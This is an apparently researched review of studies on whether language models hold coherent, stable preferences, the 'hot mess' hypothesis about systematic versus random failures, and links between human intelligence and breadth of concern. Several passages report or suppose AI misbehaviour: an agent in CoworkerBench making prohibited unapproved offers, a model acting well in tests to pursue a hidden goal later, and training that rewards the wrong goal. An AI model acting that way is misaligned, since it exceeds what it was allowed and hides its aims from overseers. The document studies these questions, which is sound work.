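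Opus 4.6 did distinguish between the versions, picking the better one over 98% of the time in direct comparisons. It may have found most of the fixed statements clearly better or clearly worse than every version on a ladder. It may also have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the ladders.

The models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models inherit contradictions from texts about subjects people disagree on. That is plausible, but of the 100 ladders, only one was about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

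### Does reasoning make models more coherent?

Six of the models took the ladder test both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
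| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. The smallest passed more often with reasoning than the largest did without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more for coherence than size does, but that conclusion depends heavily on the GPT-5.4 family. The gains for Opus and Nemotron were small, and GLM did worse with reasoning.

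The share of curves with a clear trend fell in all six models, possibly because a model that reasons is more likely to apply one general principle, such as "animal welfare matters more than where the tomatoes came from", to every version on the ladder. This would flatten the curve and raise the pass rate. The higher pass rate could reflect a real gain in coherence, but the model might also be less sensitive to details that ought to matter.

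### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that some contradictions may arise because a model switches between rankings. Their evidence is that models violated strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a buyer that favors rice over pasta and pasta over potatoes must favor rice over potatoes at least as strongly as in either of the other two comparisons. The violations were larger than in choices the researchers simulated from a single noisy ranking. But this comparison doesn't rule out more complicated noise, such as fluctuations that raise or lower the value of several items together.

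The analysis of city populations shows what several rankings might look like. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 cities by population, its most common ranking put Denver 41st, while two less common rankings put it third. The model seemed to be switching between different mistakes about Denver's population rather than between different values.

The number of rankings needed showed no simple trend with model size. For moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B needed about two rankings and the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B needed one. For jokes, Gemma 3 12B needed one and Gemma 4 31B needed about three.

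*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models rank seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of acts that violated different principles, and chose the morally worse act. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, ranging from the most severe violations to the least, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

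In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Only about one in 400 sets of random choices would fit a single ranking. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with answers that fit a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fit a mixture of rankings, which seems to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' explanation. But a mixture can be a stricter standard than a single ranking with errors. Suppose the food buyer always picks rice over pasta and pasta over potatoes, but picks rice over potatoes only half the time. These choices fit the single ranking of rice, pasta, potatoes with errors, because the buyer never picks the lower-ranked food more than half the time. They don't fit any mixture, because every ranking in it would have to put rice above pasta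 and pasta above potatoes, so the buyer would always pick rice over potatoes.

The two papers also test for mixtures differently. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predicted new answers better than one, using a statistical model that allowed for some random answers. Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities in each set to fit a mixture exactly. When they averaged each model's answers across all the sets and both orders, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. But the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Averaging over both orders is a good way to remove position bias, but averaging over different questions can create a ranking that the model never follows.

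Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the contradictions that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second-least bad in the other. But a swap between two almost equal principles also counts as a change, so the total may overstate the models' instability. The researchers also ran every model without reasoning and looked only at the first word of its answer.

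### Adding an irrelevant option

An irrelevant option can affect a model's choices even when those choices contain almost no cycles. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. All twelve models were risk averse and consistently favored a portfolio that was better on both measures. Their scores for avoiding cycles ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1.

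Then the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the first two. Under a rule economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing between the original pair. If the food buyer is three times as likely to take rice as pasta, that should still be true after a bag of stale rice appears on the shelf. The models' scores on this rule ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. GPT-4o scored 0.301, despite a perfect score for avoiding cycles. Starlings and slime moulds have shown similar effects.

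The scores may favor unresponsive models, as flat curves do in the ladder test. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, but differences between portfolios also affected its choices the least. A given difference in value affected the choices of Gemma 4 31B, which had the worst score, about forty times as much. An agent that hardly reacts to the original options will probably hardly react to a third. A change in the odds also rarely changes which option a model favors, unless the model already found the two almost equally good.

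### Do models act on their preferences?

A food buyer that says it prefers eggs from well-kept hens might not make any extra effort to find them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman looked for a similar gap between stated preferences and effort in seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting particular policies. These utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

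Next, they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese text into English. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges, which were also language models, then compared pairs of pieces written for the same task. The model had ranked the outcome at stake high for one piece and low for the other. The judges didn't know what was at stake.

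The pieces with preferred outcomes at stake won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models produced no better work even when it could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Allowing them to reason made no difference on the essay task.

The models could do better. When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and urged them to do well, their pieces won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary ones. The effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. The work got worse when success was tied to a harmful cause, so the outcome at stake could sometimes affect quality.

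This is evidence against treating a model's utilities as a general source of motivation, but it doesn't show that the model's choices were incoherent. A conscientious translator may work equally hard for every client and still prefer some clients' causes to others. A model may also do its usual work whatever the reward, or doubt that the sponsor exists. Its preferences may be real and guide its choices without affecting how carefully it writes.

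Medical decisions offer a test where actions depend more directly on preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. Each model estimated the probability of illness and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then worked out which weights on false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals would best explain each model's choices.

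Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 30%, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.7 (a 70% chance of a false alarm) and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 1.2, so deferring is best. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing illness falls to 0.4, and diagnosing becomes the best choice.

The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24–60% of their decisions, while the costs the researchers inferred matched 61–82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to explain with a low cost of deferring. Still, if the models had followed their stated costs, those costs would have matched many more of their decisions.

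When the researchers put a probability of illness in the prompt, the match with newly inferred costs rose to 85–100%. It rose even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 went from 74.6% to 100% with high reasoning and from 82.2% to 86.9% with minimal reasoning, so more reasoning seems to have helped only when the prompt gave the probability. But adding a probability also changed the inferred costs. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly, so their preferences were not stable across the two versions of the question.

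### Changing preferences about when to be paid

More capable models may be less like an ideal economic agent in how they discount the future, which is a possible source of instability. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fit the choices of more capable models better, while the standard exponential curve fit them worse.

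An exponential discounter reduces the value of money by the same percentage for each month of delay. At 5% a month, $130 in four months is worth about $106 today, so the agent prefers it to $100 now. Delaying both payments by a year reduces both values by the same proportion, so the preference doesn't change.

For a hyperbolic discounter, each additional month matters less than the one before. Suppose its formula is

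value = amount / (1 + 0.25 × months)

Then $130 in four months is worth $65, and the agent prefers $100 now. If both payments come a year later, $100 in 12 months is worth $25 and $130 in 16 months is worth $26, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger payment.

If the agent keeps using this formula as time passes, its preference will reverse. A trader could charge it a few cents to exchange $100 in 12 months for $130 in 16 months. A year later, the agent would pay again to switch back to the $100, which it could then have at once. It loses money because its preferences change, as does the man who ignores pains that will fall on a Tuesday.

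Mazeika and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that models would reverse their choices this way. One option was always immediate, so the researchers inferred the shape of the discount curve without testing the same pair of payments at two distances in time. Hyperbolic discounting can also be reasonable for an agent that doesn't know how trustworthy the payer is. If the payer keeps its promises for a year, the agent may become more willing to wait, which could prevent the reversal.

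The trend toward hyperbolic discounting in larger models may not be universal either. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reasoned before answering, didn't respond to delays and larger rewards in the orderly way that standard discounting predicts. Some of these models were small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, so their results don't directly contradict the trend.

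### How can cycles be rare if inconsistency is common?

The ladder test results and the low rates of cycles may reflect similar amounts of inconsistency. Each curve compares seven versions of an outcome with one fixed statement, which gives 21 triples containing the fixed statement and two of the versions. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o formed cycles in about 2.5% of triples. If each of the 21 triples had an independent 2.5% chance of forming a cycle, about 59% of curves would contain none, close to the ladder test's average pass rate of 59.5%.

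The close match is partly luck, because cycles tend to occur together and a curve can fail without any cycle, for instance if a version's win rate drops from 90% to 80%. But a small rate of contradiction can cause many failures when one contradiction is enough to fail a test. The same applies to the seven moral principles, which form 35 triples. If each triple had an independent 1.5% chance of forming a cycle, about 59% of sets would contain none, close to the 60% that Wasson and colleagues found.

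The tests also use different kinds of choices. Many outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list differ greatly in value, while neighboring versions on a ladder may differ only slightly. A model could stop contradicting itself about outcomes of very different value long before it became consistent about those of similar value. Counting cycles among fixed outcomes also cannot show whether a model will change its answer when a third option is added, or try harder for something it prefers. A model's preferences could therefore become more coherent without becoming more stable across contexts.

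None of these experiments shows that inconsistency rises with capability. They include too few comparable models, and some of the best results came from highly capable ones. Training may matter as much as capability. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and Koch (2026) trained models to keep to their stated probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The models' decisions became substantially more coherent, often even on subjects and wordings that were not in the training data. Developers could therefore make a model's choices more coherent without making it generally more capable.

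## Do more capable systems fail systematically or at random?

An agent that keeps failing at a task may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. If the mistake is always the same, the agent may be pursuing something its user didn't want. The "hot mess" hypothesis predicts that as agents become more intelligent, their failures will look less like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. AI models' errors on long, hard tasks do vary a lot between attempts. But the errors of larger models are not reliably more random than those of smaller ones, and random errors reveal little about what a model prefers.

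### A survey of 60 entities

The hypothesis comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He doubted that a superintelligent machine would relentlessly pursue one goal, which many arguments about the dangers of AI assume. His reason was that people constantly undermine their own plans, even though they are apparently the smartest animals. He ran a small survey to see how intelligence and coherence are related.

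Four scientists listed 60 entities in total, each covering one category: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or organizations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the scientists who wrote a list also ranked the entities, so 14 people took part. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis.

In all three categories (living creatures, organizations and models), the more intelligent one group of raters ranked an entry, the less coherent a second group tended to rank it. The raters also considered models far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

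The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. The instructions described it in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A food buyer that weighs many things may be just as consistent as one that looks only at price, but an observer would have more trouble naming its goal. Some raters may therefore have counted broad preferences as a lack of coherence.

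Sohl-Dickstein similarly worries that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because they are smarter and people understand fewer of their actions. He calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. The results are evidence of how a small group of scientists sees these entities. Experiments on animals' actual choices have shown no clear trend with intelligence.

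Even a real loss of coherence wouldn't necessarily make clever agents less effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent uses coherently. If capability doubles while that share falls from 80% to 60%, the agent becomes 50% more effective.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to replace these subjective rankings with measurements, and he later helped to develop one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

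error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers define error incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 100% if its results vary but are correct on average.

Suppose a household wants 10 eggs a week, and its food buyer brings home 11 in half the weeks and 13 in the other half. The average is 12, which is 2 too many, so the squared bias is 4. Each week's number is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The total error is 5, and variance makes up 1/5 of it, so error incoherence is 20%. Another buyer alternates between 8 and 12 eggs. Its average is right, so all of its error is variance and its error incoherence is 100%, even though its total error is lower, at 4.

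Error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when both bias and variance shrink. For example, one model might have a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and a more capable one a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.005. Total error falls by 85%, from 0.1 to 0.015, but variance's share of it rises from 10% to 33% because squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance.

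The researchers applied this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were near the frontier in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They also fixed software in the SWE-bench benchmark and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each item.

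Each software repair has to pass several automatic tests. If a model passes a test in 90% of its attempts, its error on that test is 0.1. The squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01, and variance makes up the other 0.09, or 90% of the error, so error incoherence is 90%. If the model passes only 10% of the time, the error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81, and error incoherence is 10%. For a single test, then, error incoherence equals the pass rate. The higher it is, the more likely a programmer is to get a pass by running the model again after a failure.

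### Do models make more random errors when they reason longer?

The most consistent finding is that error incoherence is higher on questions a model reasons about for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long each model typically reasoned about them, and found this pattern in every frontier model and kind of task they measured. On GPQA, the pattern was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

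Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. They found the same difference in the software repairs when they split attempts by the number of actions.

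This still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that would hold for any model. A short argument may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer one can justify more. Attempts with long reasoning would then end in more varied answers because of the question, not because long reasoning made the model erratic. The cause could also run the other way, if a model reasons longer on attempts where it hasn't found a convincing answer.

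Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy, and they slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Letting a model reason for longer therefore doesn't seem to be harmful, although an attempt that happens to run unusually long is a warning sign.

Turning on reasoning can make a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two Qwen3 models answer 1,171 questions eight times each, with and without their reasoning mode, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of math problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so the two rates were based on different sets of questions. Nine comparisons were still usable after limiting them to questions the model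 got wrong at least twice in both modes, and reasoning raised the rate in all nine.

The two results are compatible because the papers measure different things. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with each other, whereas error incoherence also reflects switching between right and wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer on half its attempts and the same wrong answer on the rest is perfectly consistent by Althoubi's measure, but much of its error is variance.

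Averaging over attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and error incoherence fell with it. For example, if squared bias and variance are both 0.01, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.0025 and error incoherence from 50% to 20%. Exam answers are easy to average, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

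### Comparing models of different sizes

Comparing larger and smaller models on the same questions tests the hot mess hypothesis more directly, because the hypothesis is about intelligence. Hägele and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. The larger models were more accurate even on the hardest questions. Their bias shrank at about the same rate as on easy questions, but their variance shrank more slowly and so made up more of the remaining error.

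Hägele and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this is selective, because error incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. One setting that does support the abstract is the 2023 survey, which measured opinions. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent", which seems a fairer description.

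Tests of more recent models haven't resolved the question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 191 general assistance and customer service tasks five times. Accuracy improved much more than consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their attempts vary more.

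But the consistency score is as high for reliable failure as for reliable success. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for a task is (2p − 1)². A model that always fails gets a perfect 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five gets 0.04. A model that starts to solve tasks it used to fail every time will therefore look less consistent for a while. Smaller models may score well partly because they always fail some tasks.

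The strongest agents still fail both systematically and at random. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday work in a simulated organization. The best agent, Astra 6.2, attempted 94 tasks three times each. It succeeded every time on 47, sometimes on 32 and never on 15. Between 42% and 59% of its failed runs were therefore on tasks that it completed in another run. The rest were on tasks that it failed all three times, though more attempts might have produced some successes.

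### Small models that imitate an optimizer

The clearest increase with size came from an experiment with tiny models. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer, which is a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. This function had four variables and was shaped like a valley much steeper in some directions than in others. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They were trained on 20,000 of the optimizer's paths and then had to search for the lowest point themselves in 2,048 small steps.

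Larger transformers ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If this held for powerful AI systems, we should expect them to fail while pursuing the right goal more often than they skillfully pursue the wrong one.

RobertM replies that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The smaller transformers followed the correct path for a while, then lost it and stalled at points they weren't aiming for. Stalling also kept their variance low, which helps explain why variance made up a smaller share of their error.

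The variance in this experiment is also of a different kind. The transformers always took their most likely next step, so a second attempt from the same starting point should have followed the same path. The researchers measured how much the end points differed across 4,096 starting points. That is a reasonable test of whether a model reaches its target from anywhere, but in the language models they measured the randomness between repeated attempts.

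The researchers also give theoretical reasons to expect random failures. One is that only a vanishingly small share of the ways a system like a language model could behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal. RobertM answers with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5 that only a vanishingly small share produce grammatical English either, yet models write it very well because developers train them to.

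Their stronger reason is that small random deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them. If each of 100 steps adds an independent deviation with a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 1. But an agent that checks and corrects its work can stop the deviations from accumulating, and a more capable agent may be better at this. Whether long tasks lead to more random failures should therefore depend on how quickly agents get better at correcting mistakes compared with how quickly the tasks people assign them get longer.

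### Does error incoherence tell us about preferences?

RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English means much more than the ratio measures. The ratio is zero for a broken program that gives the same answer to every question, and it can be very high for a model that hardly ever errs. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" without qualification. One of the researchers agreed in a reply to RobertM that the term was confusing, and the researchers later changed it to "error-incoherence".

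Error incoherence and incoherent preferences can occur separately. A food buyer whose preferences form a cycle may make the same choices on every attempt. A person playing rock-paper-scissors may vary their moves even though their goal is always to win, because being unpredictable helps them do so.

A consistent error needn't reflect an unwanted goal. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it has probably learned something false about chemistry. Exam questions and software tests are convenient because the correct results are known, but a model that fails them usually wasn't able to succeed, so the failure is little evidence of whether it was pursuing a different goal.

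Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their method requires a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. A model that behaved well in tests so that it could pursue some other goal later would show little bias until it changed course. They also worry about training that rewards the wrong thing. A model that learned the wrong goal from such training would consistently depart from its developers' intentions, and this bias would make up a growing share of its error as its other mistakes disappeared. They believe their own tasks were largely free of this problem, so their results can't show how common it is elsewhere.

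The safety questions come closest to measuring preferences, because some of them ask about topics such as self-preservation. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the dataset. They also left out the multiple-choice question sets that showed no noticeable trend, which may make the link with longer reasoning look more general than it is. When they removed the answer options, however, they reported every set, and the models' replies varied more with longer reasoning in nearly all of them.

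These results suggest that some of models' stated preferences change between attempts. Sonnet 4 may have been close to indifferent about the disconnection question, or it may have weighed different considerations each time. The experiment didn't compare larger and smaller versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that instability grows with capability. None of this work gives much support to the hot mess hypothesis as a claim about preferences, because the measurements are mostly about performance. They do give developers good reason not to assume that a larger model will fail predictably.

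Testing the hypothesis would require looking at what failed attempts have in common. Astra 6.2 solved 32 tasks in *CoworkerBench* inconsistently. In 16 of them, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failing run, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer. If an agent made unapproved offers in only some of its runs, but those offers always helped to close a sale, that would suggest it put more weight on the sale than its instructions did, even though its results varied. If its violations had nothing in common, they would look more like decision errors.

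## Do more intelligent people and animals care about more things?

More intelligent people tend to be more interested in ideas, but they don't seem to be more compassionate, and it is unclear whether they care about more things overall. Among animals, species with larger brains often behave in more varied ways, but this is weak evidence of what they want for its own sake.

### What an agent can represent

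An agent can't prefer one thing to another unless it can tell them apart. If the food buyer sees only a price and a weight for each box of eggs, how the hens live can't affect its choices. Once it can read the label and knows what a barn and a pasture are, it could start to prefer eggs from hens on pasture. More abstract concepts let an agent care about more distant things. For example, an agent with no concept of a species can't mind if one dies out.

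Learning new concepts lets an agent form new preferences, but the agent can keep its old ones. A buyer who can distinguish twenty features of an egg can still choose by price alone. Greater intelligence may therefore increase the number of things an agent can care about without changing the number it does care about.

Understanding can even reduce the number of things an agent wants for their own sake. Suppose the buyer avoids eggs from caged hens, crowded barns and farms that trim beaks, and treats these as separate concerns. It may then realize that it minds all three only because they make hens suffer. It would have one final preference rather than the three it seemed to have, even if it kept buying the same eggs.

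### Mill and Rawls on higher abilities

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that higher abilities bring wider concerns. He was answering critics who said that a philosophy based on pleasure was fit only for swine. Mill replied that people have faculties that other animals lack and, once aware of them, can't be happy without using them. He wrote that a being with higher faculties "requires more to make him happy" and can suffer in more ways. He also held that a cultivated mind finds endless interest in nature, art, poetry, history and the future of mankind.

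Mill credits broad interests to cultivation more than to intelligence. He counts as cultivated any mind with access to knowledge and some training in using its faculties, not only a philosopher's. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that soon dies in most young people if their work and company don't exercise it. He also lists selfishness and lack of mental cultivation as separate causes of an unsatisfying life, which suggests that a cultivated person could still care about nobody else.

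Mill's evidence is that people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures prefer the higher ones. But people who stick with poetry long enough to judge it are mostly people who liked it to begin with. He also says that those who give up the higher pleasures for the lower have usually lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. This makes his claim hard to test, because it lets him disqualify many of the people who might disagree.

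In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) proposes a related psychological law, the Aristotelian Principle. It holds that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities develop or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls imagines activities arranged in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before and some new ones. People tend to move up whichever chains they are on.

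The principle explains how ability could affect what people want. Training gets more strenuous as an activity gets harder, and people stop when the extra enjoyment no longer makes up for the extra effort. People whose enjoyment grows slowly with practice, which Rawls treats as a sign of lower innate ability, stop sooner and never acquire the desires that come with harder activities. For example, someone who gives up the piano after a month will probably never long to play a Bach fugue.

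Moving up a chain doesn't necessarily give a person more interests, though. Rawls says the simpler things people used to enjoy lose their appeal, so chess may replace checkers. Time and energy are also limited, so a chess master may have fewer hobbies than a beginner.

Rawls presents the principle as a tendency that implies no particular aims, and he describes a possible exception, an intelligent man who earns his living solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and lawns. Rawls says he would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man can't enjoy anything else, Rawls accepts that a rational plan of life for him would center on counting grass. Like Bostrom's agent that counts grains of sand, this man can understand far more than he cares about.

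### Intelligence, curiosity and compassion

Of the traits psychologists routinely measure, openness to experience is the closest to breadth of preferences. It includes curiosity, imagination, love of art and a taste for variety. *Intelligence, Personality, and Interests* (Ackerman and Heggestad, 1997) reviewed how personality traits overlap with intelligence, using 2,033 correlations from 135 studies. According to *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence*, that review found a correlation of 0.33 between general intelligence and openness. The correlations with extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness were all below 0.10. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim et al., 2022) later found a weaker correlation with openness, about 0.20.

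In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) estimate the correlation between intelligence and openness at 0.26, using data from 280,446 people. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also be the more open one about 58% of the time. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis in which gifted people scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on openness than other people, which would make the average gifted person more open than about 68% of them.

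Stanek and Ones also looked at narrower traits related to openness, and intelligence was much more closely linked to some than to others.

| Trait | Correlation with general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 0.28 |
| Rejection of tradition | 0.19 |
| Curiosity | 0.17 |
| Fantasy | 0.08 |
| Interest in art and beauty | 0.06 |
| Seeking variety | 0.04 |

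More intelligent people like ideas more, but they are barely more drawn to art or variety, so we can't use openness as a stand-in for every kind of interest. *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest* reports that openness correlates at 0.42 with artistic interests and at 0.25 with investigative ones, such as science. But the link with artistic interests comes largely from the aesthetic part of openness, which has little to do with intelligence. Someone could also love ideas but have very few interests, like a mathematician who thinks only about prime numbers.

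Interests may also raise intelligence scores. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, describes the psychologist Raymond Cattell's theory that personality affects where people direct their effort, and that this effort builds knowledge. Someone who prefers books to company will probably end up with a larger vocabulary and do better on verbal tests. As this theory predicts, intellectual curiosity is more closely related to scores on knowledge tests than on abstract reasoning tests.

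The evidence on compassion depends heavily on a single study. Across all the data Stanek and Ones collected, compassion had a correlation of 0.26 with intelligence, the same as openness. But more than 350,000 of the 357,568 participants came from Project Talent, a survey of American high school students in 1960. When Stanek and Ones excluded that survey in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation among the remaining 3,021 people was −0.01.

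Including Project Talent also made intelligent people look much more hardworking, orderly, energetic and even-tempered than they did in the other studies, which is a reason to give it less weight than a sample that large would normally deserve. The more able students may have thought better of themselves in general, or known which answers would make a good impression. Two related traits that Project Talent didn't affect, tender-mindedness and nurturance, had correlations of −0.05 and 0.02 with intelligence. These results give little support to people's expectation, reported by Myers and Everett, that a more intelligent agent will care more about helping others.

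### Do brighter children grow up to care about more people?

Several long-running British studies have linked intelligence in childhood to social attitudes in adulthood. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, studied 7,070 people born in 1970. Those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 tended to have more liberal attitudes at 30. They tended to be more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women and more trusting of the democratic system. Schoon and colleagues (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, studied 8,804 people born in 1958 who had taken intelligence tests at 11. People who opposed racism also tended to be socially liberal and to support gender equality, but political trust was fairly independent of these attitudes.

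Hodson and Busseri (2012) reanalyzed the same two groups, so their finding is not a third independent result. They found that lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, largely through conservative beliefs. In American data, they also found that people with weaker abstract reasoning were more prejudiced against gay people, partly because they had less contact with them. Contact could lead people to care about others they hadn't cared about before. If so, intelligence would matter only indirectly, by affecting whom people meet.

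Less prejudice doesn't always mean broader preferences, because an agent can care about more people while responding to fewer features. Suppose one employer hires on skill and race, and another only on skill. The second is fairer and probably cares about the welfare of more people, but fewer things affect whom it hires.

Brighter children also tend to become more economically conservative, which people don't usually associate with wider concern. *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?* used two British groups, each with over 7,100 people, who took intelligence tests at 10 or 11 and answered questions about economic policy in their early thirties. Children who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence were, on average, 0.20 to 0.26 standard deviations more economically conservative as adults. This held after adjusting for the parents' social class,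 but people who did well at school may also have had more to lose from higher taxes. Brighter children seem to become more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones, so what they favor changes, but the number of things they care about may not.

### Separating ability from education

More intelligent people usually spend longer in education, which may cause some of these differences. In Deary and colleagues' study, educational qualifications accounted for part of the link between intelligence and liberal attitudes, while occupational class accounted for none of it.

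*Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Isen and colleagues followed 2,769 young people in Minnesota from age 17 to 29. At 17, the more intelligent were no less traditional than the others. By 29, those who never went to college had become slightly more traditional, and their intelligence made no measurable difference to how their views changed. Those who went to college became less traditional, and the change was larger among the more intelligent. Similarly, among 3,291 of the participants' parents, intelligence strongly predicted less traditional attitudes only in those who had been to college.

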